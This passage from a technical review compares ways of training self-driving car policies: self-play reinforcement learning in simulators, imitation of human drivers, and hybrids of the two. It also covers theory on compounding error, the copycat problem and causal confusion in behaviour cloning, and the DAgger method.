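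The simulator also varies almost everything else, including how strongly vehicles respond to the controls and how fast they can go. In a fifth of all simulations no traffic lights work, and in the rest many individual lights are missing. Up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason. Training excludes the experience collected by these erratic road users, so the policy learns to cope with their behavior without adopting it.

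The designers limited red lights to ten seconds or less during training. Discounting makes rewards beyond the light worth less the longer the car waits, so at a long enough light, running it would have a higher expected value than waiting. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the policy still waits at the much longer red lights in benchmarks.

GIGAFLOW can learn from consequences because simulated driving is fast and cheap. It runs 38,400 copies of its towns at once on eight graphics processors (GPUs) and covers 7.2 million km an hour. At that rate, it takes an hour and a quarter to match the 5.6 million miles in Waymo's imitation study. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days, and costs under $8,000 at the quoted rate of less than $5 per million km. Unlike Waymo's data, however, the simulation includes no real people, only copies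 of GIGAFLOW's own policy.

Until recently, simulators were too slow for learning from reward. According to Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive 2.0*, an earlier simulator called Nocturne ran about 2,000 steps a second, so training took days. The lab's PufferDrive simulator runs 300,000 steps a second on a single GPU. Emerge Lab reports that it can train policies to near-perfect scores on 10,000 recorded traffic scenes in about 15 minutes, compared with 24 hours in earlier work.

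These simulators are fast partly because they give the policy the positions of nearby road users directly instead of camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that self-play directly from images takes too much compute for large driving models, so it first trains a policy on positions and then trains a camera-based policy to learn from it.

A policy needs variety as well as practice. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports self-play experiments with different numbers of training maps. In tests among cars following the Intelligent Driver Model, policies trained on 10 maps had at-fault collisions in 43% of scenes. The rate fell to 6% with 1,000 maps and 3% with 10,000, but did not improve further with 50,000. GIGAFLOW had only eight basic maps, but they contain 136 km of road, and road users can start anywhere on them.

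GIGAFLOW's policy learned to look well ahead. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, a reward one minute away keeps about 82% of its value. In one test, the policy chose a different route because of an obstruction 156 metres down the road. The policy also beat planners built specifically for CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, although it had not trained on driving data from any of these benchmarks.

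"Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play" is best known for reporting an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between collisions or departures from the road in simulation. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and as many as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

But the simulated test was much easier than the training. The researchers removed the random disturbances to vehicle movement, limited each simulation to 50 vehicles and restored ordinary traffic lights. They let the policy decide 15 times a second instead of about three, and made vehicles appear slightly larger to it so that it would leave more room. Most importantly, every vehicle ran the same policy with cautious settings. The result is good evidence that cautious copies of GIGAFLOW can share a road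 with almost no accidents, but it does not show how often the policy would crash when driving among people. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues make no claim about real roads.

Other teams have not always matched GIGAFLOW's results. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, in a similar way on a map of a real city. Their policies performed worse than GIGAFLOW on CARLA and Waymax, which they attributed partly to flaws in their reward.

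### More hazards, or more efficient training

Wu and colleagues argue that random variation alone leaves out too much. GIGAFLOW has no roadworks, crash scenes or jaywalkers, and it represents every obstacle as a stationary vehicle. Their system, TerraZero, built at the company Applied Intuition, adds such hazards to the training scenes through procedural generation, in which a program assembles each scene from parts according to random choices.

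TerraZero starts with the layout of a real street. It places the learning road users at random and adds others that follow fixed rules. These can include parked buses, a rear-end pile-up, a lane closed with cones, or a pedestrian crossing far from any crosswalk. Some cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model in an assertive or cautious mode, and may switch modes partway through a scene. Others run a stronger rule-based planner. The rule-following road users add dangers and stop the learner from relying on everyone else to behave as it does. TerraZero also hides the destination from 30% of the learning vehicles, so that the policy learns to drive sensibly without a clear goal.

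TerraZero takes only the real streets from recordings to train the policies that Wu and colleagues report. Those policies start from random network weights and train without human demonstrations. On eight GPUs, TerraZero simulates up to 2.8 million road-user steps a second. Wu and colleagues list GIGAFLOW at 530,000, its speed without the filter that discards uninformative steps. With the filter, GIGAFLOW reaches 1.2 million.

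A single TerraZero policy scored highest on both the val14 and InterPlan benchmarks among the planners that Wu and colleagues compared. InterPlan's roadworks, accident sites and jaywalkers closely resemble the hazards in TerraZero's training. The result supports practising dangers in simulation, but someone first had to think of each kind of hazard and program it. A mattress falling off a van would have to be programmed separately, unless practice with other obstacles prepared the policy well enough.

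OpenGigaflow, released in 2026, instead stays close to Apple's original design. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that it can run the GIGAFLOW training recipe on one GPU instead of eight. With eight newer GPUs, it reaches 10.5 million road-user steps a second. Its developers are the car-parts supplier Valeo, New York University's Emerge Lab and KE:SAI, the lab behind the imitation policy that beat Alpamayo.

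Its policies train only on CARLA's synthetic towns, yet Charraut and colleagues report benchmark results matching those of GIGAFLOW, TerraZero and DriveZero. This counts against the idea that synthetic maps limited GIGAFLOW's performance. The code and trained policies are public, so outside researchers can check the results and change one part of the training at a time. The lower hardware requirement makes such experiments affordable for a university group.

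### DriveRL and the need for self-play

Reinforcement learning can work without self-play. DriveRL, the part of Xiaomi's system that learns to drive, normally controls only one car. Each simulated scene starts from a real moment in nuPlan. In half the scenes, the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements, and in the other half, the vehicles follow an approximation of the Intelligent Driver Model. The recordings supply the starting positions and short-range goals, but DriveRL gets no reward for matching the human driver's actions.

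Its reward at each step is

$$r_t=h_t+(1-d_t)\Big(g_t+\frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6}q_{t,k}\Big)$$

The term *h*ₜ contains the penalties for serious events. A new collision adds −1, and leaving the road adds a speed-dependent penalty with a base of −2. If such an event ends the drive, *d*ₜ is 1 and the rest of the formula does not count; otherwise *d*ₜ is 0. The car receives *g*ₜ = 0.5 once, when it first comes within 1.5 metres of a goal.

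The six values *q* are soft scores between 0 and 1 for staying within the lane, keeping to its centre, clearance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. DriveRL multiplies them, which largely prevents good performance on one from compensating for poor performance on another. If the car drives perfectly except that it follows another vehicle far too closely, and scores 0.2 for time to collision, the product is 0.2, whereas the average of the six scores would be 0.87. GIGAFLOW's reward adds its terms, so good performance on one can compensate for poor performance on another.

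Dividing the soft reward by 110, the number of steps in a 22-second drive, limits its total to 1 point. A car standing safely in its lane could collect much of that point, so the goal bonus provides the main incentive to move. The formula also has no penalty for running red lights, which Xiaomi measures separately.

DriveRL's critic makes eight separate estimates, one for serious events, one for goals and one for each soft score. Engineers can use them to see which kind of problem the critic predicts. The critic can also help while the car is driving. In an optional mode, DriveRL samples alternatives to its default action, simulates each one a few steps ahead, and switches only if one is clearly better. With 64 candidates, this raised the average nuPlan score by about half a point out of 100.

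DriveRL trained for 21 hours on 96 GPUs, or about 2,000 GPU-hours, close to GIGAFLOW's 1,900. Its car took about 52 billion steps during training, roughly a twentieth of the trillion that GIGAFLOW's road users took in total. DriveRL still scored slightly higher than GIGAFLOW on val14.

Xiaomi also tested self-play directly, with the policy controlling the main car and up to ten of the vehicles around it. The best self-play variant had about the same average nuPlan score as ordinary DriveRL, and *DriveZero* reports no consistent advantage. Xiaomi attributes this to nuPlan's use of the Intelligent Driver Model for background vehicles, which means a policy gains little there from having learned to handle more natural traffic. The same reasoning applies to the nuPlan tests with replayed traffic, in which the other drivers cannot react.

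This explanation is plausible, but Xiaomi's experiment cannot confirm it because the two versions differed in more than their traffic. The self-play version ran a quarter as many simulated scenes at once and trained for twice as many updates. A better test would put both policies among simulated drivers who respond as people do. For now, the comparison suggests that a policy can do well on nuPlan by learning from the consequences of its own actions, even if the surrounding traffic never improves.

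Xiaomi still chose self-play for real roads, arguing that replayed and rule-based cars do not respond to the learner as human drivers would. It trained the self-play version on its own driving logs and has run it on a small fleet, including on a crowded city street. It has published a video of that drive, but no comparison with a version trained without self-play.

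## The case for combining the two

Supporters of combining the two methods argue that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Recordings of human drivers contain plenty of ordinary driving, so a policy can learn from them how people follow, merge and give way. They contain very few near-collisions, but the policy can learn to handle those through a penalty for crashing. The reward can also be simple, because it only has to mark the outcomes to avoid, and the policy can learn the rest from the recordings.

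### Waymo's BC-SAC

In 2022 Lu and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, tested this idea on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their method, BC-SAC, adds the objective of behaviour cloning to that of reinforcement learning:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T},\pi,\rho_0}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

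The weight λ sets how much imitation counts. In familiar traffic, both the imitation term and the reward term guide the policy. If the car drifts into a situation that the recorded human drivers never encountered, the recordings provide little guidance and the policy relies mostly on the reward.

The reinforcement learning half is soft actor-critic (SAC). Its critic rates each possible action in a state, and the policy learns to prefer highly rated actions. A bonus for varied choices keeps the policy exploring. Training alternates between the two halves, with eight updates towards the reward for each update towards the human's actions.

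The reward is the two-term formula described earlier, which penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge. Lu and colleagues also tried a flat penalty of −1 for each collision or departure from the road, and the policy failed more often. The graded formula penalises a gap of 40 centimetres more than one of 80, so the policy gets feedback before a collision happens.

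To see where each method helps, the researchers ranked ten-second recordings by difficulty. They trained a classifier on about 86,000 labelled examples to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash if it drove the same scene again. They applied it to 4 million recordings and picked out the hardest 1%, 10% and 50%. A failure is any collision or departure from the road during the ten seconds. Progress is the distance covered along the route, relative to the human driver's distance.

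| Method | Training data | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all cases | Progress, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | All | 9.74% | 4.35% | 99.0% |
| Closed-loop imitation | All | 7.28% | 2.48% | 99.6% |
| Reward only | All | 5.29% | 6.66% | 77.8% |
| BC-SAC | All | 3.72% | 3.35% | 95.3% |
| Behaviour cloning | Hardest tenth | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Closed-loop imitation | Hardest tenth | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
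| Reward only | Hardest tenth | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | Hardest tenth | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

When trained on all the data, the cloning policy fails nearly twice as often as the reward-only policy in the hardest cases, but the reward-only policy does worse over all cases. BC-SAC does better than both on each measure of failure.

Every method failed less often when it trained on the hardest tenth of cases. BC-SAC then failed in 2.59% of the hardest cases, 38% less often than closed-loop imitation, which trains in simulation to make whole drives resemble human ones. Over all cases, closed-loop imitation still failed less often, at 2.45% against 2.81%. The gap is about as large as the variation between training runs, so the two may be equally good at ordinary driving.

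BC-SAC also covered less distance. After training on the hardest tenth, it drove 88% as far as the human, and a car can avoid some collisions by making less progress. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress restored much of the distance with little loss of safety, while a large one made the driving worse.

A third set of runs provides the best support for the argument about thin data. These runs used only the hardest 1% of recordings, 40,000 segments instead of 6.4 million. Cloning's failure rate over all cases rose to 6.85%, from 4.35% with the full data. BC-SAC's rose only slightly, from 3.35% to 3.38%, although its progress dropped to 75% and varied widely between runs.

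All these tests used log replay, so the other road users could not react. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of BC-SAC and 40 of closed-loop imitation. In 15 of the BC-SAC failures and six of the closed-loop imitation failures, the car departed from the recorded driver's movements and a replayed vehicle then ran into it. Replay therefore probably makes BC-SAC look worse than it is. Seven other BC-SAC failures involved straying into another lane or merging badly, while closed-loop imitation had no failures of this kind. BC-SAC's reward contains nothing about lanes.

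The reward-only policy was also a weak baseline, because it got no credit for progress and trained only among replayed traffic. GIGAFLOW and DriveRL have since done well on benchmarks without copying human actions, using fuller rewards and far more training. BC-SAC's results show that demonstrations can make up for a very simple reward, but not how much they add to a good one.

### Imitation first, then reward

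BC-SAC learned from both signals throughout its training, but most systems now train the policy to imitate first and then adjust it with reinforcement learning. *RAF-VLA* (2026) calls this the standard strategy for recent driving models built on vision and language. The policy can already drive when the second stage begins, so it does not need millions of attempts to learn to stay on the road.

The second stage often uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It works like PPO but needs no critic. The policy draws several plans for the same scene, a scorer gives each a reward *r*, and the advantage of plan *i* is

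$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four plans for a left turn score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, the last because it ends in a collision. Their mean is 0.625 and their standard deviation 0.36, so the advantages are about +0.8, +0.5, +0.5 and −1.7. The update makes the first three plans more likely and the fourth much less likely.

To stop the new policy from drifting too far from human driving, many systems compare it with a frozen copy of the imitation policy. They subtract a penalty from its reward, and the penalty grows as its action probabilities move away from the copy's. Some self-play systems use a similar penalty.

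*PlannerRFT* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Diffusion Planner, an imitation policy trained on a million nuPlan clips. The car drives in closed loop among replayed traffic. At each step the policy draws eight plans, and a scorer rates each over the next four seconds. The car carries out the first action of a randomly chosen plan, then plans again.

GRPO learns nothing from a group of plans that all score the same. Diffusion Planner's eight plans were often nearly identical, so Li and colleagues added a second network, used only in training, that pushes them apart by up to 2.5 metres sideways and 25% in speed, depending on the scene. In difficult scenes, all eight plans could crash and score zero, so the researchers gave credit for the time before the crash. A plan that crashed after three seconds then scored higher than one that crashed after one. They also retained a behaviour-cloning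 term to keep the planner close to human driving.

Fine-tuning raised the score on val14 from 82.80 to 84.46 with reactive traffic, but only from 89.87 to 89.96 with replayed traffic. On Test14-hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenes, the score rose from 69.22 to 72.21 with reactive traffic and from 75.99 to 77.16 with replayed traffic. As with BC-SAC, the reward helped most in the harder cases. But Dauner and colleagues' rule-based planner still scores higher with reactive traffic, at 92.12 on val14 and 75.19 on Test14-hard.

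After imitation training, NVIDIA trains Alpamayo with a reward that penalizes collisions, jerky movement, and distance from the human driver's path. This stage also keeps the whole model close to its imitation-trained version. To save computation, NVIDIA concentrates on scenes where the model gives high probability to plans that earn low reward, and mixes in a similar number of random scenes.

*Alpamayo-R1* reports that the reward stage cut the rate of close encounters with other road users from 6.9% to 3.7% in a 500-million-parameter version of the model. Most of that drop came from the safety term, since the rate was 6.2% with rewards only for good explanations and for paths that match them. Rewarding the explanations alone made them better but less truthful, because the paths then matched them less often than before. NVIDIA measured these effects on recorded clips, so the results do not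 show how much the reward stage improves closed-loop driving.

For later models, NVIDIA has built AlpaGym, which runs the reward stage in closed loop inside AlpaSim. NVIDIA suggests starting with a simple reward that weights progress by 1, collisions by −10, leaving the road by −5 and distance from the recorded path by −0.01. The last term weakly encourages the car to follow the human driver's path. AlpaGym also includes a learned traffic model whose vehicles react to the car, which removes the main limitation of Lu and colleagues' experiment. NVIDIA has not published a measured gain from the software, which *AlpaGym* describes as in early development.

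### Training the two side by side

In *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to the two-stage method. They argue that fine-tuning can make a policy forget what it learned from people, and that starting from an imitator limits how much the policy can improve on it. Their alternative, PaIR-Drive, trains two separate networks in parallel.

The first network is an ordinary imitation policy. The second learns to improve a given path. During training, it starts from the human's recorded path and tries variations, such as moving left or slowing down. Each variation can branch again two steps later, and the network keeps the most promising branches. NAVSIM scores the resulting paths, and GRPO updates the network. On the road there is no human path, so the second network starts from the imitation policy's plan. A third network then estimates every candidate's score and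 picks one. Since the second network never trained on a particular imitation policy's plans, engineers can attach it to a different policy without retraining.

Lian and colleagues attached it to two imitation policies. Transfuser, which combines camera and laser data, rose from 84.0 to 89.7 on NAVSIM, compared with 87.9 with the usual fine-tuning. DiffusionDrive, which generates paths by diffusion, rose from 88.1 to 91.2. On version 2 of the benchmark, Transfuser gained 6.9 points and DiffusionDrive gained 3.6. But the comfort score fell from 100 to about 93 for Transfuser and 94 for DiffusionDrive.

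Part of the gain may come from choosing among plans rather than from reinforcement learning. When Lian and colleagues added only the network that picks a plan to DiffusionDrive, its score rose from 88.1 to 90.2. They compare this with 94.0 for the complete system, but that score comes from taking the best of six attempts. The complete system ordinarily scores 91.2, only one point higher than DiffusionDrive with the picking network alone.

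*CoIRL-AD* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has two planning networks compete, one that learns by imitation and one that learns from reward. They share the layers that interpret the camera images, and they learn without a simulator, using only nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 recorded street scenes. Another network predicts what the scene will look like after a plan is carried out, so that the plan can be judged on its longer-term effects.

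Every 100 training steps, the system compares the rewards that the two planners have earned. If the rewards are close, it changes neither planner. If one planner is moderately ahead, the system moves the other's parameters halfway towards that planner's, and if the gap is large, it copies them outright. The imitation planner was ahead more often for the first 20,000 steps, and the reward-trained planner was ahead more often after that.

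The reward-trained planner stays close to human driving because its reward for each step shrinks with the distance from the human's movement. A safe step that differs by a metre receives 37% of the full reward, and any step after a collision receives none. This guards against errors in the predicted scenes, but gives the planner little incentive to find a safe manoeuvre that the human did not use.

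CoIRL-AD reduced collisions from 0.22% to 0.18% compared with its imitation baseline, and from 9.16% to 7.28% in 124 scenes that were hard for either policy. When both policies were trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, CoIRL-AD had an average path error of 0.70 metres, compared with 0.93 for the baseline. The overall collision figures are weak evidence because all the tests were open loop, and changing the weight of one small imitation term moved the collision rate between 0.18% and 0.23% with no clear pattern.

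Zheng and colleagues also tried the usual order, imitation followed by reward, and the policy collapsed, with collisions in 4.32% of cases. They attribute this to the lack of a simulator. The network that predicts future scenes had been trained only on good driving, so it predicted good outcomes for unusual manoeuvres, and the policy learned to make them. A simulator that registers crashes would have corrected this. The result therefore shows a risk of learning from predicted outcomes, but it is little evidence about fine-tuning in a proper simulator.

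### Whether fine-tuning inherits the imitator's limits

Lian and colleagues' claim about a ceiling has some mathematics behind it. Take a single decision with the usual anchor, whose strength is β. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty for leaving the imitator π_ref is

$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\,r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose a lorry has stopped so suddenly that only swerving avoids a crash. Swerving earns a reward of 1 and braking earns 0, but the imitator swerves only 0.1% of the time. With a weak penalty for departing from the imitator (β = 0.1), the best fine-tuned policy swerves 96% of the time. With a stronger penalty (β = 0.5), it swerves only 0.7% of the time. If the imitator never swerves, the fine-tuned policy won't either, however large the reward.

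The policy also has to try the swerve before it can learn that swerving works. If it swerves with a probability of 0.1%, only about one in 125 groups of eight plans will include a swerve. The imitator therefore limits fine-tuning most in rare emergencies, where the reward is supposed to help.

Defenders of fine-tuning reply that training can search more widely than the imitator would, and PlannerRFT supports this. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned without the network that pushes plans apart, the score on the hard reactive scenes rose by only 0.65 points over a matching version of the imitator, compared with 4.03 points with the network. Pushing the plans apart at random lowered the score by 2.36 points, so wide search was not enough by itself.

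The fine-tuned planner also learned at least one manoeuvre that the imitation policy had failed at. In one scene, the imitation policy started a lane change, got stuck between the two lanes and crashed. After 10 million training steps, the fine-tuned planner avoided the crash by staying in its lane, and after 25 million it changed lanes decisively.

Such gains could still come from extra practice on hard scenes. Li and colleagues tested this by training a planner by imitation on the same scenes. They collected about 144,000 nuPlan scenes. The original planner scored below 90 in 24,691 of them and crashed or left the road in 10,417.

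| Further training | val14, reactive | Test14-hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.80 | 69.22 |
| Imitation, scenes below 90 | 82.08 | 67.55 |
| Reward, scenes below 90 | 84.46 | 72.21 |
| Reward, all scenes | 84.88 | 70.43 |
| Reward, failures only | 77.48 | 63.75 |

Further imitation training on the difficult scenes made the planner slightly worse, while reward training on the same scenes made it better. The last row supports the other half of Lian and colleagues' objection, since a planner trained only on its failures lost much of its ordinary driving skill, even with a cloning term to limit how far it changed. *WorldRFT* (2025) made a similar comparison on nuScenes, training one version by supervised learning and another by reward with the same safety objective. The collision rate was 0.10% with supervised learning and 0.05% with reward, though both figures are very small and come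 from open-loop tests.

Lian and colleagues' own comparison of fine-tuned systems gives mixed evidence on whether a system's imitation training limits its final performance. Transfuser, ReCogDrive and DriveDPO scored 84.0, 86.8 and 88.8 after imitation and finished in the same order after fine-tuning, at 87.9, 89.6 and 90.0, as one would expect if such a limit exists. A fourth system, AutoVLA, rose from the lowest imitation score, 80.5, to the highest final score, 92.1, but that final score takes the best of six attempts.

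PaIR-Drive also gains less with a stronger imitator, so training in parallel does not obviously remove the ceiling. The benchmark may be part of the reason, since the human drivers' own paths score 94.7 on NAVSIM, only 6.6 points above DiffusionDrive but 10.7 above Transfuser. PaIR-Drive closes about half the gap in both cases. When its second network started from the human paths, it raised their score to 95.5, so by this measure learning from reward can improve on human driving as well as on the imitators.

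But that measure favours the reward-trained systems. PaIR-Drive and PlannerRFT are trained on much the same formulas that the benchmarks use for scoring, and the imitation policies are not, so some of the improvement may be a better fit to the scoring rules. The gains are also small enough for chance to matter. In *Learning Diffusion Planners from World Feedback*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion planners on closed-loop results in two separate driving systems, and the improvement was no larger than the difference between training runs that started from different random numbers.

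## What happens when an imitating car leaves the recorded path

Engineers add a reward stage largely because a cloned policy has little to guide it once its own errors take it away from the recorded driving. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is travelling at 15 m/s in a lane 3.5 metres wide, and nearly all the recorded drivers stayed within 15 cm of the centre. A small steering error moves the car 20 cm to the right and points it one degree towards the kerb. On a straight road, human drivers mostly hold the wheel still, so the policy does the same. The car then drifts another 26 cm to the right every second and reaches the edge of the lane in about 2.3 seconds. Each new position looks less like the recordings than the last, so the policy's steering gets less reliable just as the car needs a correction.

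### How quickly mistakes can add up

In 2010 Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad compounding error can get, a result restated by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Each decision has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for any moment that the car spends outside its lane. A drive consists of *T* decisions. In the states that the expert visits, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε. The expected total cost *J* of the cloned policy π then satisfies

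$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+T^{2}\varepsilon$$

where π* is the expert. The square is there because a longer drive gives the policy more chances to make a first mistake and also more time to suffer from it.

At ten decisions a second, a 60-second drive has *T* = 600. If ε = 0.0001, the bound is 36 steps, or 3.6 seconds, outside the lane. If the policy never recovers from a mistake, the expected time outside the lane is about half the bound, because the policy has a 5.8% chance of making at least one mistake during the minute, and the first mistake leaves the car outside the lane for about 300 steps on average. For a two-minute drive, the bound rises to 144 steps.

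Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which trains the policy on the states that it gets itself into. If the policy's error rate in those states is ε, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+uT\varepsilon$$

Here *u* is the most cost that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately. With *u* = 1, the same numbers give a bound of 0.06 costly steps instead of 36. The improvement depends on how quickly the expert can recover from a mistake. If recovery may take three seconds, *u* could be 30 and the bound 1.8. If some mistakes are beyond recovery, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is 36 again.

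The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is. DAgger's error rate is measured in more unusual states, where the expert may be harder to imitate, and its full guarantee adds a constant to the bound. Both figures are worst cases. Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem in which cloning does as badly as its bound allows, but a real policy may have been trained on enough small corrections to steer back from 20 cm off the path most of the time.

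### When long drives need not be a problem

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue that the *T*² bound makes cloning look worse than it has to be. They count the drives that contain a mistake instead of the individual mistaken decisions. With an error rate of 0.0001 per decision, about one minute-long drive in 17 can contain a mistake if the mistakes are scattered, but as few as one in 10,000 if they all fall in the same few drives.

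Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same state. The policy and the expert then follow the same path until they first disagree, so a drive is equally likely to contain a disagreement whichever of them is driving. The extra cost is at most that probability times the maximum cost of a whole drive, which is 600 here. This limit is 36 if the mistakes are scattered but only 0.06 if they are concentrated.

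Foster and colleagues then show that training with the logarithm in the behaviour-cloning formula limits this chance directly. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{extra cost}\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of recorded drives, *R* is the most that a drive can cost, and |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses from. The length of the drive does not appear. If the only cost is a crash that ends the drive, *R* is 1 and longer drives are no harder to imitate. If every step can have a cost, *R* equals *T*, and the bound grows in proportion to *T* instead of its square.

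Driving meets some of the conditions for this result. Driving networks use the same parameters at every step, which keeps |Π| from growing with the length of the drive. Many also train with logarithmic loss, though planners that minimise squared distance do not.

Other conditions are harder to meet. The result assumes that some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. A human driver may slow down because a child ran behind a van ten seconds ago, and no network that receives only the last second of camera images can reproduce that. The dependence on *T* can then return under some measures of the mismatch. Human drivers are also inconsistent, so halving the error can take four times as many recorded drives instead of twice as many. In the worst case, the number needed grows with *T*² if every step can carry a penalty.

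Foster and colleagues tested their theory partly on a toy car that moves forward through a grid and can stay in its lane or shift left or right around obstacles. The cloned policy did slightly worse on longer courses, apparently because those courses required a more complex policy. A simulated walking robot did about equally well whether it had to walk for 50 steps or 500. In these tests, the imitator had the same kind of network as the expert, so it could in principle match the expert exactly. It might not be able to match a human driver exactly, and Foster and colleagues expect that consulting the expert again will often help in practice.

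Steering raises a further difficulty because the angle varies continuously, and a policy never matches the human's exactly. Every drive therefore contains a disagreement, so counting disagreements is uninformative. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially in such cases. An error that grows by 1% with each decision is about 390 times as large after 600 decisions, so one millimetre becomes 39 cm.

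The result applies even to systems in which disturbances die away on their own. The proof uses two systems with different experts, chosen so that the recordings do not reveal which system the learner faces. Each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilize the other. A simple policy that imitates the recordings well must destabilize one of the two. If the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can rule out exponential growth.

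Cloning still works if the recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path, and more complex policies can also avoid the problem. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, a diffusion policy drifted less than plain cloning, and less still when it carried out actions in blocks of four or eight without new observations in between. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that such blocks are enough when the system is stable on its own.

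A car with its wheels held straight does not return to its lane, although a controller that follows a planned path provides some of the missing stability. Blocks also delay reactions. At ten decisions a second, a block of eight lasts 0.8 seconds, and a car moving at 15 m/s travels 12 metres in that time. These proofs, like Ross and Bagnell's, concern specially built worst cases. They show that a low error on recordings guarantees little, but not that a cloned car will usually leave the road.

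### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A cloned policy can also fail while it is still in the middle of its lane. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and then drives for ten seconds. At ten decisions per second, a policy that repeats the driver's previous action, braking or accelerating, is wrong only once in 400 decisions, when the light turns green. On the road, that policy would keep repeating its own braking and never move off. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copycat problem and explains it with a similar example.

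Wen and colleagues argue that an imitating policy can learn to repeat its previous action when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can work out that previous action from its inputs. Two camera images, for example, reveal the car's speed. They trained policies on two successive observations in six simulated robot tasks. In all six, the imitating policy's next action was easier to predict from its earlier ones than the expert's was, and more predictable policies tended to perform worse. Some policies trained to make a robot run never started to move.

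In ordinary traffic, an imitating policy often copies its current speed. People usually drive at about the same speed as a moment earlier, so a policy can predict most of its future speed from its current speed. According to KE:SAI, a policy that learns to do this brakes too late when the car ahead slows down.

The copycat problem is one form of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the light may learn to brake only when it is on. This rule fits the recordings almost perfectly, but when the policy is driving, only its own braking turns on the light, so it never starts to brake.

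Extra information can therefore make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an experiment by Wang and others in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The experiment compared two policies that differed only in whether they received the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
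| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy that used past positions predicted the recordings better but drove about half as far and needed more interventions. The collision figures vary too much to be strong evidence on their own.

Another shortcut involves target points, which mark the intended route for the policy. On recorded drives, these points lie on a sensible path, so steering towards them is easier than interpreting the camera images. KE:SAI reports that policies then steer towards a target point even when it lies off the road. *LEAD* (2025) finds that this bias persists despite existing remedies. It attributes the bias to route information that is too sparse and to networks that do not combine this information well with visual input.

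Shortcuts and compounding error make each other worse. A policy that copies its past speed repeats its own errors as well as the expert's, so an unnecessary slowdown can continue until the car stops. De Haan and colleagues suggest that many failures blamed on unfamiliar states are due to causal confusion. More recordings of ordinary driving may not help, because the shortcut fits those recordings too.

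Several remedies limit what the policy uses from its inputs. Wen and colleagues train a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation, and train the policy to prevent this while keeping any information that also helps predict the next action. This method needs only recordings, but they tested it on simulated robots, not cars. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network to drive with any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset works by consulting an expert or by letting the policy drive and measuring its reward. Letting the policy drive involves a little trial and error, so it requires a simulator or a place where the policy can make mistakes safely.

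### Asking the expert again

DAgger starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The policy then drives, and an expert gives the correct action for each state the car reaches. Each new policy is trained on the original recordings and all the expert's answers so far, and the process repeats. After the first round, the data includes views from 20 cm off-centre, paired with the expert's instruction to steer left.

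Ross and colleagues compared plain cloning with DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, using a simple policy that steered five times a second from small images. With plain cloning, the kart kept falling off however many laps the expert recorded, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after five rounds of training, and never did after 15. In a Super Mario game, cloned players often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from further away, and DAgger added examples of what to do from close up.

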